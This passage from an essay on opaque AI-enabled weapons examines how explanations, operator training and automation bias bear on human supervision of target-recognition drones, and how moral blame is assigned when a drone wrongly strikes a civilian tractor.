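Wood warns that explanations given to a weapon's human supervisor can be too thin or too detailed. He borrows an example from Rudin, in which two heat maps explain an image classifier's analysis of one photograph of a dog. One map shows the evidence that the animal is a Siberian husky and the other shows the evidence that it is a transverse flute, but they look almost the same. A supervisor shown only the first map would have trusted it. A fuller explanation might expose the problem, but it would take longer to read than combat allows and might require the training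 of a computer scientist.

Wood also expects explanations to encourage too much trust. An army might conclude that a soldier trained on one explainable system can safely operate another, or that anyone careful enough can supervise a drone whose decisions come with explanations. Officials might settle for meeting an explainability requirement and neglect the months of joint practice that he thinks do much more for safety.

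### The handler and the dog

Wood wants soldiers to think of themselves as handlers of an opaque weapon rather than its users. He compares the weapon to a combat assault dog. A handler who has trained with a dog for a long time can usually predict what it will do, including when it will misbehave. An animal psychologist may know more about what drives dogs in general but be worse at predicting that particular dog's behavior.

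Wood illustrates this with his dog, Buddy, who has at least six kinds of sniffing that Wood can tell apart. If Buddy is looking for a place to relieve himself, Wood takes him to some grass. If Buddy has smelled food, Wood puts him on the lead at once, because some human food is poisonous to dogs. Written notes on the differences would not help a stranger much, because a description of the sniffing for food as "faster and more frantic" is no use to somebody who has never seen Buddy sniff normally.

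The example partly supports the other side. Wood knows why Buddy is sniffing, and he says the reason determines what he has to do. He learned the reasons by living with the dog instead of reading an explanation. So the example is good evidence that people can learn to understand an opaque creature by spending a long time with it, and weaker evidence that they can manage without understanding its reasons.

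Drone crews would find it hard to get to know their drones in this way, because a one-way attack drone, unlike a dog, doesn't come back from its mission. Crews can learn some of the same things from other drones running identical software, but only if they see what those drones saw and find out what they hit, which is impossible with drones that transmit nothing. A software update may then suddenly change how the drones behave. Puscas (2022) warns in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a UNIDIR study, that systems that continue to learn will require additional kinds of training so that operators can understand them correctly and adjust their trust.

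A handler can also call the dog back. Like the earlier comparison with search dogs, Wood's therefore works best for drones that people watch and can stop. With other drones, operators have to use what they know about the drone when they decide whether to launch it.

### Good faith and cautious settings

Much of Wood's argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that armies at least try to follow the ethics and laws of war. Such an army reviews its weapons for legality, trains its systems on as many situations as it can, and searches thoroughly for faults before it deploys anything.

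The assumption is fair when deciding how a conscientious army should spend its money. Such an army might well save more civilians with another month of exercises than with a better heat map. The assumption is less suitable for deciding what rule should bind all armies, because rules matter most where good faith is in doubt. In the Zaporizhzhia case, Russian operators sent drones with "propane tank" on their target list towards a civilian petrol station, and no amount of practice with the drones would have made that a careful attack. A legal requirement for explicability would not have stopped the operators either if they were willing to ignore it. But it could have made someone state beforehand what the drones would attack, and that statement would have been incriminating.

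Wood's second assumption is that armies acting in good faith will choose cautious thresholds. Even if they do, a cautious threshold protects only against doubtful matches. A threshold of 0.9 protects a tractor that scores 0.6, but not one that scores 0.91 because the network has misclassified its loader as a gun. To prevent such confident mistakes, an army has to do more than raise the threshold a little. It has to find the cause, or use trials to learn where the mistakes happen and keep the drone away from those places.

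### Air defence crews and their machines

The best-known failures of human supervision come from air defence, where crews have worked with automated weapons for decades. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to faults in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the system that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. They describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid and continued because the organisation's practice was to default to the automatic settings.

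The Patriot of 2003 classified aircraft by rules that its engineers could read, rather than with a learned recogniser. The airmen still died, which fits Wood's view that the working relationship between crew and machine matters more than whether the machine is explainable. But their deaths also fit the demand that users know what will trigger their weapon. A crew that knew which friendly flights could look like an incoming missile would have had a reason to hesitate when the screen showed a missile.

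*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) includes case studies of army and navy air defence. It concludes that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable people into obvious errors, and that organisations can reduce it through training, design and procedure.

Wood's main example of failed teamwork is the American cruiser USS Vincennes, whose crew mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for a fighter in 1988 and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. He quotes an account that blames a poor interface and overconfidence in the ship's Aegis combat system. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) say instead that Aegis correctly identified the airliner as civilian, and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected what it showed. Both accounts support Wood's claim that the crew and the machine worked badly together. But they would call for opposite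 lessons in training, so "better teamwork" is not much of a remedy until investigators know whether the crew trusted Aegis too much or too little.

### Experiments with enemy aeroplanes

Accidents are too few and too complex to show how common automation bias is, so Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aeroplane belonged to their own forces or the enemy's by looking at the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail.

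After five practice rounds, each participant judged ten aeroplanes, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, a supposed team member then gave advice, and the participant could keep or change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been tested extensively or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right.

People with the least experience and knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. If this pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could make drone operators more dangerous by teaching them just enough to feel confident. However, the researchers measured people's background in AI and did not assign it, so something else about the knowledgeable participants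 may explain their restraint. The sample also included few experts, as only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered the factual questions about AI correctly.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, and civilians 9.0%. These rates understate how often people followed wrong advice, because they include rounds where the advice was right, which was about half the time. When the researchers counted only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%.

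The drone over the market town in the second section wrongly flagged about 20 civilian objects in every 1,000. If an operator had to approve each attack and made mistakes as often as the cadets, the operator would approve attacks on between one and two of those 20, compared with three or four at the civilian participants' error rate. The true figures would probably be worse, because participants in the experiment made a decision before they saw the advice, whereas an operator usually sees the machine's label first. An army could copy the experiment by having operators classify each object before they see the software's label.

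The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, but that figure is doubtful and may overstate their distrust of the AI. It seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with an answer the cadet had already got right. The 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, or 1,180 in all, and received AI advice in about 44% of their rounds. That makes roughly 519 easy rounds with advice, and the paper's percentages are based on 516, so they seem to cover nearly all of those rounds. Kahn and colleagues themselves caution that people may have kept an answer because they were confident in it, not because they distrusted the AI.

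Another of their results bears more directly on Wood's position. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively, while the civilians hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Without being told how the AI recognised aeroplanes, the cadets adjusted their trust to a single fact about its testing, roughly as Wood hopes soldiers will.

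It is uncertain why the cadets did better. They knew more about AI, but in the combined sample, knowledge of AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice. However, a simple test like this could miss a tendency that rises and then falls as knowledge increases. The cadets had also volunteered for a small amount of course credit, and they took part three years after the civilians. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now", though he thinks it shows what training could achieve.

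### When the machine gives reasons

None of these participants received an explanation with the advice. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, tested the effect of explanations in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The experiments used a close replica of a real AI system that recommends targets. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants tended to distrust the system, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explanatory features reduced this distrust and led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

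Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, adds in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI. More detailed information closed the gap. He reports no evidence of automation bias, and argues that legal scholars have repeated their fear of automation bias so often that the fear risks becoming conventional wisdom without proof. He warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

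The comparison he describes can show whether people prefer one source over another, but is less good at showing whether they check either one. Someone who approved every strike without reading the file would show no bias towards the AI over the officers. It is also unclear whether closing the gap was an improvement. If the AI's recommendations deserved less trust than the officers', the participants were right to be warier of the AI, and the explanations removed that caution.

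The type of explanation probably mattered. A reader who summarised the paper on Schneier on Security says the second experiment's scenarios included three points of source data. If so, participants saw some of the evidence behind a recommendation, which a person can weigh and perhaps check against other reports. A heat map of a network's sensitivity doesn't give an operator evidence of this kind. The result is encouraging for explanations that point to evidence about the target, but we can infer little from it about explanations that describe the software.

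A review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that automation bias falls most when a design makes people think critically about the machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or mentally demanding can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. For weapons, Puscas recommends displays that reveal part of the AI's process as one way to deal with its opacity, but warns that they add complexity and can compromise human control. Wood's fear about overtrust therefore has some support, though it applies more to bad explanations than to explanations in general.

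People can also trust a machine too much and too little at once. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) had people check facts online with AI predictions to help them. When the AI was confident, people put in less effort, yet they still gave its prediction less weight than it deserved, mainly because they overrated their own judgement. The best policy the researchers found was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people.

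On a drone, that policy would mean attacking without human approval whenever the score was high. The policy makes sense for fact-checking if the AI's confidence is well founded, since a wrong answer there is seldom fatal. In a weapon, the confident mistakes most need a human to catch them, but according to this experiment, people make the least effort on those.

Making the machines more reliable does not solve this. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more errors of this kind with automation that was consistently accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. This is a problem for the view that a drone only needs to be predictable. A supervisor who has watched a drone identify 500 vehicles correctly has good reason to trust it on the next one, but that trust makes the supervisor less likely to notice if the drone mistakes a tractor for a target.

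Trust also depends on the setting. Earlier research had relied on surveys alone, but an experiment reported by the Australian Army Research Centre observed people making decisions about lethal force in realistic simulations. Its findings suggest that people may not always take an AI tool's data into account. People may overtrust AI in one task and neglect it in another, so an army would have to test its own operators with its own drones.

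### Twenty seconds for a human life

The most disputed evidence about supervision in an actual war concerns Lavender, the Israeli target-recommendation software mentioned in the section on bias. The report of 20-second reviews comes from one of several unnamed Israeli intelligence officers whom the magazines +972 and Local Call interviewed for an April 2024 article. Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the campaign, according to a passage from *Black Box Warfare* that another reader quoted on Schneier on Security.

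Israel's military rejected this account. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists, and that the software is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that an attack would comply with international law and the army's own restrictions. Israel maintains that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force.

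Kahn and colleagues likewise think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect. Citing a Washington Post investigation, they write that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders were prepared to accept. There is no public log of how long the reviews took, so outsiders cannot determine whether the early reports were correct.

If the officers' account is right, no explanation of why Lavender flagged someone could have helped much, because 20 seconds is hardly enough time to read a reason, let alone doubt it. The number of targets would not be a good excuse for such short reviews. One person could spend 20 seconds on each of 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Ten minutes each would take about 6,200 hours, which 30 people could manage in the same five weeks. An army that can find 30 analysts but settles for 20-second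 reviews has therefore chosen them, though even ten minutes might be too short to verify that somebody is a combatant.

If Kahn and colleagues are right, the decisive choice was the level of confidence that commanders accepted. Safety then depended on the commanders' caution, which Wood takes for granted. The dispute over the 20 seconds matters a great deal for judging what Israel did, but either way, people senior to the individual reviewer made the important decisions. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that if senior officers write standing procedures instructing soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault is the officers', and it is a mistake to call it the operators' automation bias.

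This may also explain why soldiers can be wary of AI in an experiment but quick to approve its suggestions in a war. A participant in a study judges a few strikes, knows that researchers are watching and has no commander waiting for the next target. Shereshevsky illustrates the pressure by comparing a human-led process that finds 100 targets a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day. An analyst working 2,000 hours a year could spend 20 hours on each target from the human-led process, but less than ten minutes on each one from the AI system.

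Wood and colleagues caution that criticism of one type of military AI will not always apply to another, and Lavender's errors are not evidence of how well a drone recognises tanks. But people need time to review targets with either system. An operator who must approve a drone's targets as fast as the drone finds them may have even less than 20 seconds, and if the drone attacks on its own, nobody reviews its targets.

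### What each person needs to know

Designers need the deepest understanding because they are best placed to investigate. They should know what the recogniser relies on, as far as current methods can show, and which faults they have looked for and not found. Article 36 and Wood hardly disagree on this. Designers also need to explain their findings in words a commander can use, such as "fails when the sand is wet", which is more useful in a briefing than heat maps.

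A commander does not need to understand an autonomous drone's network. But before launching the drone, the commander should have the record of tested conditions described earlier and be able to say what will make the drone attack and what it tends to confuse with its targets. This standard comes close to what the campaigners ask for, but it would still allow some learned recognisers. If testers find that civilian cars with a covered roof load are nine times as likely to be flagged as other cars, they have identified an external condition that triggers the weapon without examining the network's parameters. But if the commander can only say that the drone attacks things that look like tanks, Moyes's objection still applies.

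Designers will often be unable to say what a drone's recognition software relies on. The less anyone knows about why the drone works, the more closely the battlefield has to resemble the trials, so the sensible response is to narrow its use. A commander can do without an explanation only where the battlefield closely matches the trials.

An operator who supervises a drone in flight needs practice with that drone, including its mistakes, and should know that a high score is not proof. During the attack, evidence about the target is more useful than information about the software. A second camera angle or a report from somebody on the ground can expose a mistake that an explanation produced by the same network might repeat. The operator also needs enough time to look and the authority to refuse. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, an article on transparency in military AI, observes that armies are more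 likely to voluntarily adopt measures that give operators a general understanding of a system than to address accountability fully. That understanding is of little use to an operator who must approve a target every few seconds.

If the drone has no operator, the commander must also do the operator's job, before launch. Nobody will be there to notice that the lorry is full of pipes or that a family has stopped beside it, so the commander must judge in advance whether such things are likely in that area during that hour, and whether the drone would hold its fire. The commander cannot make this judgement, even by Wood's standard, if the maker keeps the drone's test results and the things it is known to confuse secret from the army that buys it.

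## Who is responsible when nobody can say why a drone struck?

Philosophers usually hold that people can be blamed for a harm only if they had control over what happened and knew, or could have found out, what their actions might lead to. Matthias (2004) combines these two conditions in *The responsibility gap*, the paper that gave this debate its name. On this account, people are responsible only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives based on those facts.

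Suppose the farmer died when a drone struck the tractor it had scored 0.91 as an armoured vehicle. The commander could still choose whether to launch the drone, however opaque it was. Nobody could call it back once it was flying, but that was because it had no radio link. A radar-homing weapon whose targeting rule fits in one sentence can be just as impossible to recall, while an operator with a working link can stop an opaque drone. Opacity threatens the knowledge condition for responsibility, because nobody knew that the drone would target this tractor and nobody can say afterwards why it did. It weakens control only indirectly, because people cannot steer away from an outcome they don't foresee.

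Matthias also points out that "responsible" can mean either that a person should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or that others may rightly blame or praise her. The dispute is mostly about blame. The commander can still explain what she sent the drone to do and why she thought the fields would be empty, though she cannot tell the family why the drone classified their father's tractor as a tank.

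### How the gap is supposed to arise

Matthias begins with ordinary machines. A manual tells the operator what the machine will do in normal use, and in this way the manufacturer hands over control. If someone using a candle properly burns his house down, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. In outline, the argument then runs:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict it.
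2. The makers of a neural network cannot read what it has learned, and if it goes on learning in use, tests cannot fully show it either.
3. So the makers cannot tell the operator exactly what the machine will do, and the operator cannot predict it.
4. Supervision often cannot make up for this, because the machine is too fast or too far away, or has better information than the person watching it.
5. In a growing number of cases, therefore, it is unfair to hold anyone responsible.

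Matthias thinks modern societies cannot do without such machines, so morality and law will have to deal with the gap. The Irish Times (2023) reported his view that closing it means tackling powerful companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules.

The second step is most convincing for machines that keep learning while in use. One of Matthias's examples is an office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have tested the version that did this, because it developed only after the lift was in use. But if a drone's recogniser has parameters that stay fixed after training, testers can examine the exact version that will fly. The claim that people cannot do without the machine is also weaker in war. Matthias has planetary exploration, traffic control and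 medical diagnosis in mind, whereas a commander who doubts a drone can often use another weapon or wait.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow draws a harsher conclusion from similar premises. He holds that an army fights justly only if someone can fairly be blamed for the deaths it causes, and he considers the programmers, the officers and the machine itself. If the programmers warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong target, the army took on that risk. And the more the weapon's choices come from its own experience, the less responsible the programmers are for them. Officers answer for the risks of ordinary weapons, but Sparrow thinks this becomes unfair once the weapon really chooses its own targets. Punishing the machine would, in his view, be pointless because it cannot suffer. He finds no one else to blame, so he concludes that using such a weapon is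 wrong.

Sparrow was writing about machines far more independent than a drone that matches pictures to a list of classes. His premise about just war is too strict if it requires a guilty person for every death, because a freak gust can carry a shell into a house, and no army could then fight justly. If it requires only that someone explain the death and make amends, it doesn't rule out drones, because a commander could do both. The most plausible version compares the drone with the soldier it replaces. If a soldier had fired at the tractor in good light without looking properly, people could have blamed him for the farmer's death. When a drone makes the same mistake, there is no soldier to blame for failing to look.

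### Ignorance that is somebody's fault

A driver who falls asleep at the wheel doesn't know what is happening when he crashes and can't control the car. People still blame him because he knew he was tired when he set off. Philosophers call ignorance culpable when a person should have remedied it, or at least allowed for it. On this view, it can be reckless to launch a weapon that one knows is unpredictable, and the decision to launch it is then what makes someone blameworthy for the strike.

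An essay on Philosophy News argues that people have a duty to anticipate and watch for harm from AI because they already know that black-box models cannot reliably explain particular decisions and perform poorly when conditions differ from their training data. Filler applies similar reasoning to armies in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*. He argues that nobody can ethically use a system in a setting where people cannot reliably understand it, and that commanders who do so anyway are culpable. He attributes any accountability gap to an institution's negligence or deliberate choice. He compares the commander to a ship's captain who is asleep in her cabin when her crew negligently causes a collision. The navy relieves her of command because it was her job to build a crew that acts responsibly without her.

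Matthias anticipates part of this reply in a footnote. He grants that people can know statistically how a learning machine will behave, but says that this doesn't guarantee against errors and so doesn't help to settle who is responsible. This is probably the weakest point in his argument. Suppose a drone wrongly flags 2% of tractors, and 20 tractors are at work below it. If the errors are independent, a commander who knows both numbers can work out that there is about one chance in three of attacking at least one farmer. She doesn't know which farmer it would be or what about his tractor would cause the error, but a man who fires into a crowd doesn't know whom he will hit either. Although the statistic can't prevent the error, it is enough to justify blaming someone who ran the risk without a good reason.

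That last condition limits the reply. Suppose careful trials show a 1 in 1,000 chance of a wrongful strike on each flight, and every flight has an important military purpose. A commander who launches a drone is then hardly reckless. Over 1,000 flights, though, the chance of at least one wrongful strike is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and over 5,000 it is more than 99%. The officials who approved the programme could be almost certain that it would kill somebody by mistake, even though each commander could reasonably expect her own flight not to.

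At scale, responsibility therefore moves up to the people who can see the total. But their decision may be defensible too, for example if artillery would have killed more civilians. In that case nobody is to blame for the farmer's death, much as nobody may be to blame for a death on a well-built road. Culpable ignorance explains why someone is to blame in many cases that look like gaps, but not in cases where everyone took due care.

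### Being in command and accepting the blame

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich rejects the gap argument's premise that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. He thinks superiors can be responsible because they are in command, even if they don't steer every movement of those under them. Roughly, what matters is whether the harm depends on the order. The farmer's death does, because the drone flies only if the commander gives the order.

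If people were responsible whenever the death depended on what they did, too many would be implicated, since the farmer would also have lived if a mechanic had forgotten to charge the battery. The commander differs from the mechanic because it was her job to weigh the attack. But her role mainly establishes that she had control, while the problem opacity causes is a lack of knowledge. If the maker concealed what the drone mistakes for armoured vehicles, the commander controlled whether it flew but could not have known the danger, and most of the blame would move to the maker.

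In a 2022 paper, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard describe a "moral gambit" in which a person who uses an autonomous weapon hopes it will work as planned, knows it may not, and accepts moral responsibility in advance for whatever it does, including effects nobody could predict. They also require that responsibility be assigned fairly, so an army could not just pay a volunteer to take the blame.

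Accepting the blame for an effect that really was unforeseeable doesn't seem to make that blame fair. Promising to feel guilty about tomorrow's weather doesn't make me guilty of it. A promise to answer for something is different, because people can take on duties to explain, apologise and compensate without being at fault. Under the gambit, a particular person owes the farmer's family these things. It may also change behaviour before the launch, since an officer who must accept responsibility for every possible outcome has a strong reason to ask for the test results. Taddeo and Blanchard conclude that the gambit is permissible for non-lethal autonomous weapons but not for lethal ones.

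*Meaningful human command* (2023) suggests a more practical form of advance commitment, in which a commander would draw up "advance control directives" for the autonomous system before deployment. The paper also reports a view on which people are in meaningful control when they are morally and legally responsible for the decisions they make with an AI. If that is what control means, using the commander's control to prove that she is responsible would be circular. The directives could still be valuable as a dated record of what she intended and had thought about.

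### Extending a will or handing it over

In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2026), Nathan Wood, who also compares opaque weapons to dogs, takes the argument about control further than Himmelreich does. Meaningful human control is the disputed standard for how much human judgement over a weapon is enough. Wood argues that people can keep such control even when they cannot watch or stop the weapon after launch, as long as it extends its user's will.

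Wood's simplest example is an office thermostat. He sets it to 72°F, it runs the heating without further input, and the resulting temperature is still his doing. He then imagines a smarter thermostat that learns how warm he feels and adjusts the room to suit him. One day he wears a thick sweater, the thermostat cools the room, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition is at risk of falling ill. The thermostat had no information about the colleague. Wood thinks the thermostat was under his control throughout and that he simply failed in his duty to think of his visitor.

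Wood uses the example to reply to the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. They require that a controlled system respond to the relevant human moral reasons, and that its actions be traceable to someone with a proper moral understanding of them. Wood objects that no law requires a weapon to respond to reasons. People respond to reasons when they set the rules the weapon follows.

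Users can limit what a weapon does by picking one with a short range or a small warhead, restricting where and when it operates, choosing which sensors must agree before it attacks, or raising the confidence threshold. Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration to tell a tank from a car, but can't tell a tank from a bulldozer or a heavy farm machine. A careful user keeps it away from building sites and sends it over farmland only at night, when farmers are at home but tanks may still be out. If a soldier orders it to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square, knowing it might hit a bulldozer, and it does, Wood holds that the soldier had control. He compares this to throwing a grenade into a building from which the enemy is firing, when civilians might be inside.

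Other systems lead people to stop deciding for themselves. Wood's main example is software that recommends targets. The software gives its answer first, the analyst comes to trust it more than his own judgement, partly because of automation bias, and eventually he simply approves what it recommends. On Wood's view, a person can therefore have less control over a program that only recommends targets than over a drone that attacks on its own. This is a useful correction to the habit of judging human control by how many people approve a strike.

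The distinction works very well for the bulldozer because the user knows about the bulldozer. Wood himself insists that launching a weapon is not enough and that users must be competent, which means knowing the weapon well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do. With an opaque recogniser, the list of known confusions is never complete. A soldier who orders the destruction of "every armoured vehicle" has willed something fairly definite, but the network separates armoured vehicles from other things using criteria that nobody has read. The soldier chooses the words of the order but leaves the network to determine what they cover.

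Wood accepts that opaque AI can make a weapon less predictable, but he regards this as a possible failure to distinguish civilians from combatants rather than a loss of control. The label may not matter much for blame. Someone who launches a weapon without knowing how it behaves can be blamed whether he has lost control of it or used it negligently, as Wood says of a man who fires blindly into the air. A user who learned everything there was to learn about the weapon and was unlucky cannot be blamed, and Wood's account does not identify anyone else who can be.

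### Three sets of choices behind one strike

The replies are easier to judge with more facts about the tractor. Suppose the designers tested the recogniser on 300 pictures of tractors. It wrongly flagged two, so they reported an error rate of 0.7%. Only four of the tractors had a front loader, and both errors were among those four. The defence ministry bought the drone based on that rate. A commander then launched one over 20 tractors at midday during the harvest, and ten of them had front loaders.

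| | What they chose | What they could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Designers | The training and test pictures, the classes, the default threshold, what to tell the buyer | That two of four tractors with loaders had been flagged, which called for more tests |
| Commander | The area, the hour, and whether to launch | That it was harvest time, and that the reported rate implied a risk to farmers |
| State | The tests it required before buying, who may launch, how many drones to use | That one average can hide a group with a much higher rate |

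Nobody knows why the network confuses loaders with guns, but that hardly affects who is responsible. Two errors in four photographs are too few to establish a rate, but they are a clear reason to photograph a hundred more tractors with loaders. The designers could have seen this without reading the network's parameters. By Matthias's argument, they would not be to blame for failing to predict this particular strike, but they could have predicted this kind of strike. Sparrow allows programmers to pass a risk on to the army by warning it, but the designers did not do so, because the 0.7% average gave no warning about loaders.

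On the commander's information, the drone had about a one in eight chance of flagging at least one of 20 tractors (1 − (298/300)²⁰). If it actually flags half of all tractors with loaders, it would flag about five of the ten below, so she badly underestimated the danger through no fault of her own. But one in eight is already a high chance of attacking a farmer. If the tanks would still have been there at midnight, she is to blame even on the figures she had. If they were about to overrun a village, she may have a good defence, and the designers would bear more of the blame for their misleading figure.

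The ministry bought the drone without asking how its errors were distributed, and any other unit with the same drone has the same fault. The ministry also decided who may launch it. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that a superior should take the decision whether to deploy an opaque system away from a subordinate who lacks the judgement to make it. A superior who knew that this commander was careless and left her in charge would therefore share the blame.

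Unlike the Shapley shares described earlier, blame does not have to add up to a fixed total, so the designers' fault does not shrink because the ministry was lazy. Armies have to guard against each party blaming the others. Filler warns of senior leaders who use their lack of knowledge to push accountability down to the operators, which he calls a "moral car wash".

A real gap in responsibility may remain even when nobody is at fault. In such a version of the case, the designers tested hundreds of tractors with loaders and the drone flagged none, the ministry checked the breakdown of the results, and the commander launched at night over fields that had been empty all week. The drone then killed a farmer who had gone out to rescue a stranded trailer. Whether this is worse than an ordinary accident of war depends on whether a competent soldier in the same place would have recognised the tractor.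 If so, the army gave up a safeguard when it sent a drone, and somebody should at least be able to explain why that was worth it.

Responsibility for the Zaporizhzhia strike is much easier to assign. Whatever the network responded to, the reporting indicates that people chose both the kind of target and the petrol station.

### Killing without a reason

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015) that it matters why someone kills, as well as whom. They would therefore object to an autonomous drone even if it hit only tanks and a commander answered for every strike. They ask the reader to imagine a racist who joins an army because he wants to kill people of a certain group, but obeys every rule and shoots only lawful targets. Most people would find something wrong with sending him because his reasons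 are bad, even though he acts just as a decent soldier would. An autonomous weapon has no reasons at all, and they think that is also a moral defect.

Filler answers objections of this kind by pointing out that rifles and cruise missiles do not intend to kill anyone either, and nobody thinks them defective for it. The intention belongs to the person who uses them. This is convincing for a missile that someone has aimed at a particular tank, but a person who uses an autonomous weapon needs a reason that covers targets she has never seen. "Destroy the tanks in that valley, because they are about to attack" seems to cover them, since each tank in the valley is there to attack, which is her reason for destroying it.

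Opacity makes this answer less convincing. Suppose the recogniser responds to the contrast between tank and sand. The drone hits a real tank that the commander wanted destroyed for a good reason, but it attacked because of a patch of pale ground. Her reason and the cause of the strike led to the same target, so nobody could tell from the result that they differed. This is much less likely with an aimed missile. The right-reasons objection is therefore stronger against a learned recogniser than against a transparent autonomous weapon, a point Purves and colleagues give little attention.

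They treat the objection as one reason against autonomous weapons, which other reasons could outweigh. If a drone would kill half as many civilians as frightened infantrymen, it would be odd to send the infantrymen just so that the killing was done for proper reasons. Filler similarly argues that commanders who refuse a more discriminating AI weapon to keep themselves morally safe are accepting avoidable deaths. But he also rejects the claim that machines are morally superior because they never panic or take revenge. Machines cannot recognise mercy either, and there are lawful killings that a decent soldier would not carry out.

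A related worry is that people may defer to the machine, accepting its conclusions on trust without following the reasons for them. *Moral deference and morally worthy attitudes* (2025) argues that people have some reason to avoid deferring to others on moral questions. Morally worthy attitudes require sensitivity to the reasons behind a moral claim, so someone who takes the claim wholly on trust is badly placed to have them. An officer who accepts that a strike is justified because a screen shows it in green may be right, but it is doubtful whether he can properly regret the deaths if he never understood what was supposed to justify them.

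Wood thinks that a person who simply defers to a machine stops acting as a moral agent, but cites a 2024 paper by Fritz as a defence of deferring to highly reliable recommendation software. Deference makes sense on matters of fact. If an instrument measures distance better than I do, my own guess adds only error. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, is more cautious. He accepts that some AI systems have proved reliable enough to count as authorities, but he wants users to weigh the outputs alongside their own reasons rather than in place of them. He is writing about knowledge in general, not weapons.

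A commander can rely on software for the factual claim that a target is a tank, as she relies on a rangefinder, provided that tests have shown it to be reliable in those conditions. But whether attacking the tank is worth the risk to a nearby farmhouse is a moral judgement, which a score for "armoured vehicle" does not include. Because an autonomous drone attacks on the factual match, its user has to make the moral judgement beforehand, about a farmhouse she may not know exists. Even Lange's limited deference depends on demonstrated reliability, which a drone over unfamiliar ground does not have.

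### Kherson, where people made every choice

In the Ukrainian city of Kherson, Russian pilots have been attacking civilians with manually steered drones. Slugger O'Toole (2026), a Northern Irish opinion blog, retells the account a street trader called Yuriy gave the BBC. On 4 August a drone followed him through a market where he was laying out vegetables. He held up a handful of garlic to its camera to show that he was not a soldier. The pilot attacked anyway, and Yuriy survived with concussion and shrapnel wounds.

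According to the blog, a United Nations commission of inquiry concluded in May 2025 that such attacks along the right bank of the Dnipro amounted to the crime against humanity of murder. Nearly 150 civilians had died in the ten months it examined. The commission drew on more than 300 videos and 600 Telegram posts, many of which the perpetrators had published themselves. In June 2026 Ukrainian prosecutors named ten servicemen of one Russian regiment as suspects in their absence, but no court has yet been able to take them into custody.

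The pilots in Kherson clearly meet both conditions of blame, because they had control until the last second and could see whom they were attacking. They intended the attacks, and no algorithm obscured their decisions. Yet the victims have had no more justice than they could have expected if a black box had chosen them. The blog concludes that the responsibility gap has become an enforcement gap, and that campaigners expect human control to protect more people than it can.

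This does not refute Matthias or Sparrow, who asked whether anyone deserves blame, not whether the culprit will be caught. Filler separates traceability, the ability to reconstruct what happened, from accountability, which requires a person to answer for it. In Kherson there is a great deal of traceability but very little accountability. Supporters of a ban can also reply, as the blog acknowledges, that human atrocities are a poor reason to give the same power to machines that nobody can prosecute.

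The comparison supports the blog's argument about evidence less well. According to the blog, people once feared that software would make killings impossible to reconstruct, but drone warfare has instead produced its own video record. That record exists because pilots need live video to fly the drones. A drone that chooses its own target and transmits nothing leaves no footage for its unit to boast about or for investigators to collect.

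The blog also cites the scholar Ramón Reichert, who writes that armies regard what humanitarian organisations call a responsibility gap as an acceptable error rate. With a piloted drone, an outsider can often tell an error from a crime by watching the video. If an army lowered the threshold on an opaque drone and sent it over a market, the deaths would look like errors. The evidence that they were not would be in the army's own files: the list of classes, the threshold, the area, and the name of whoever approved them.

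## What does the law require of an opaque weapon?

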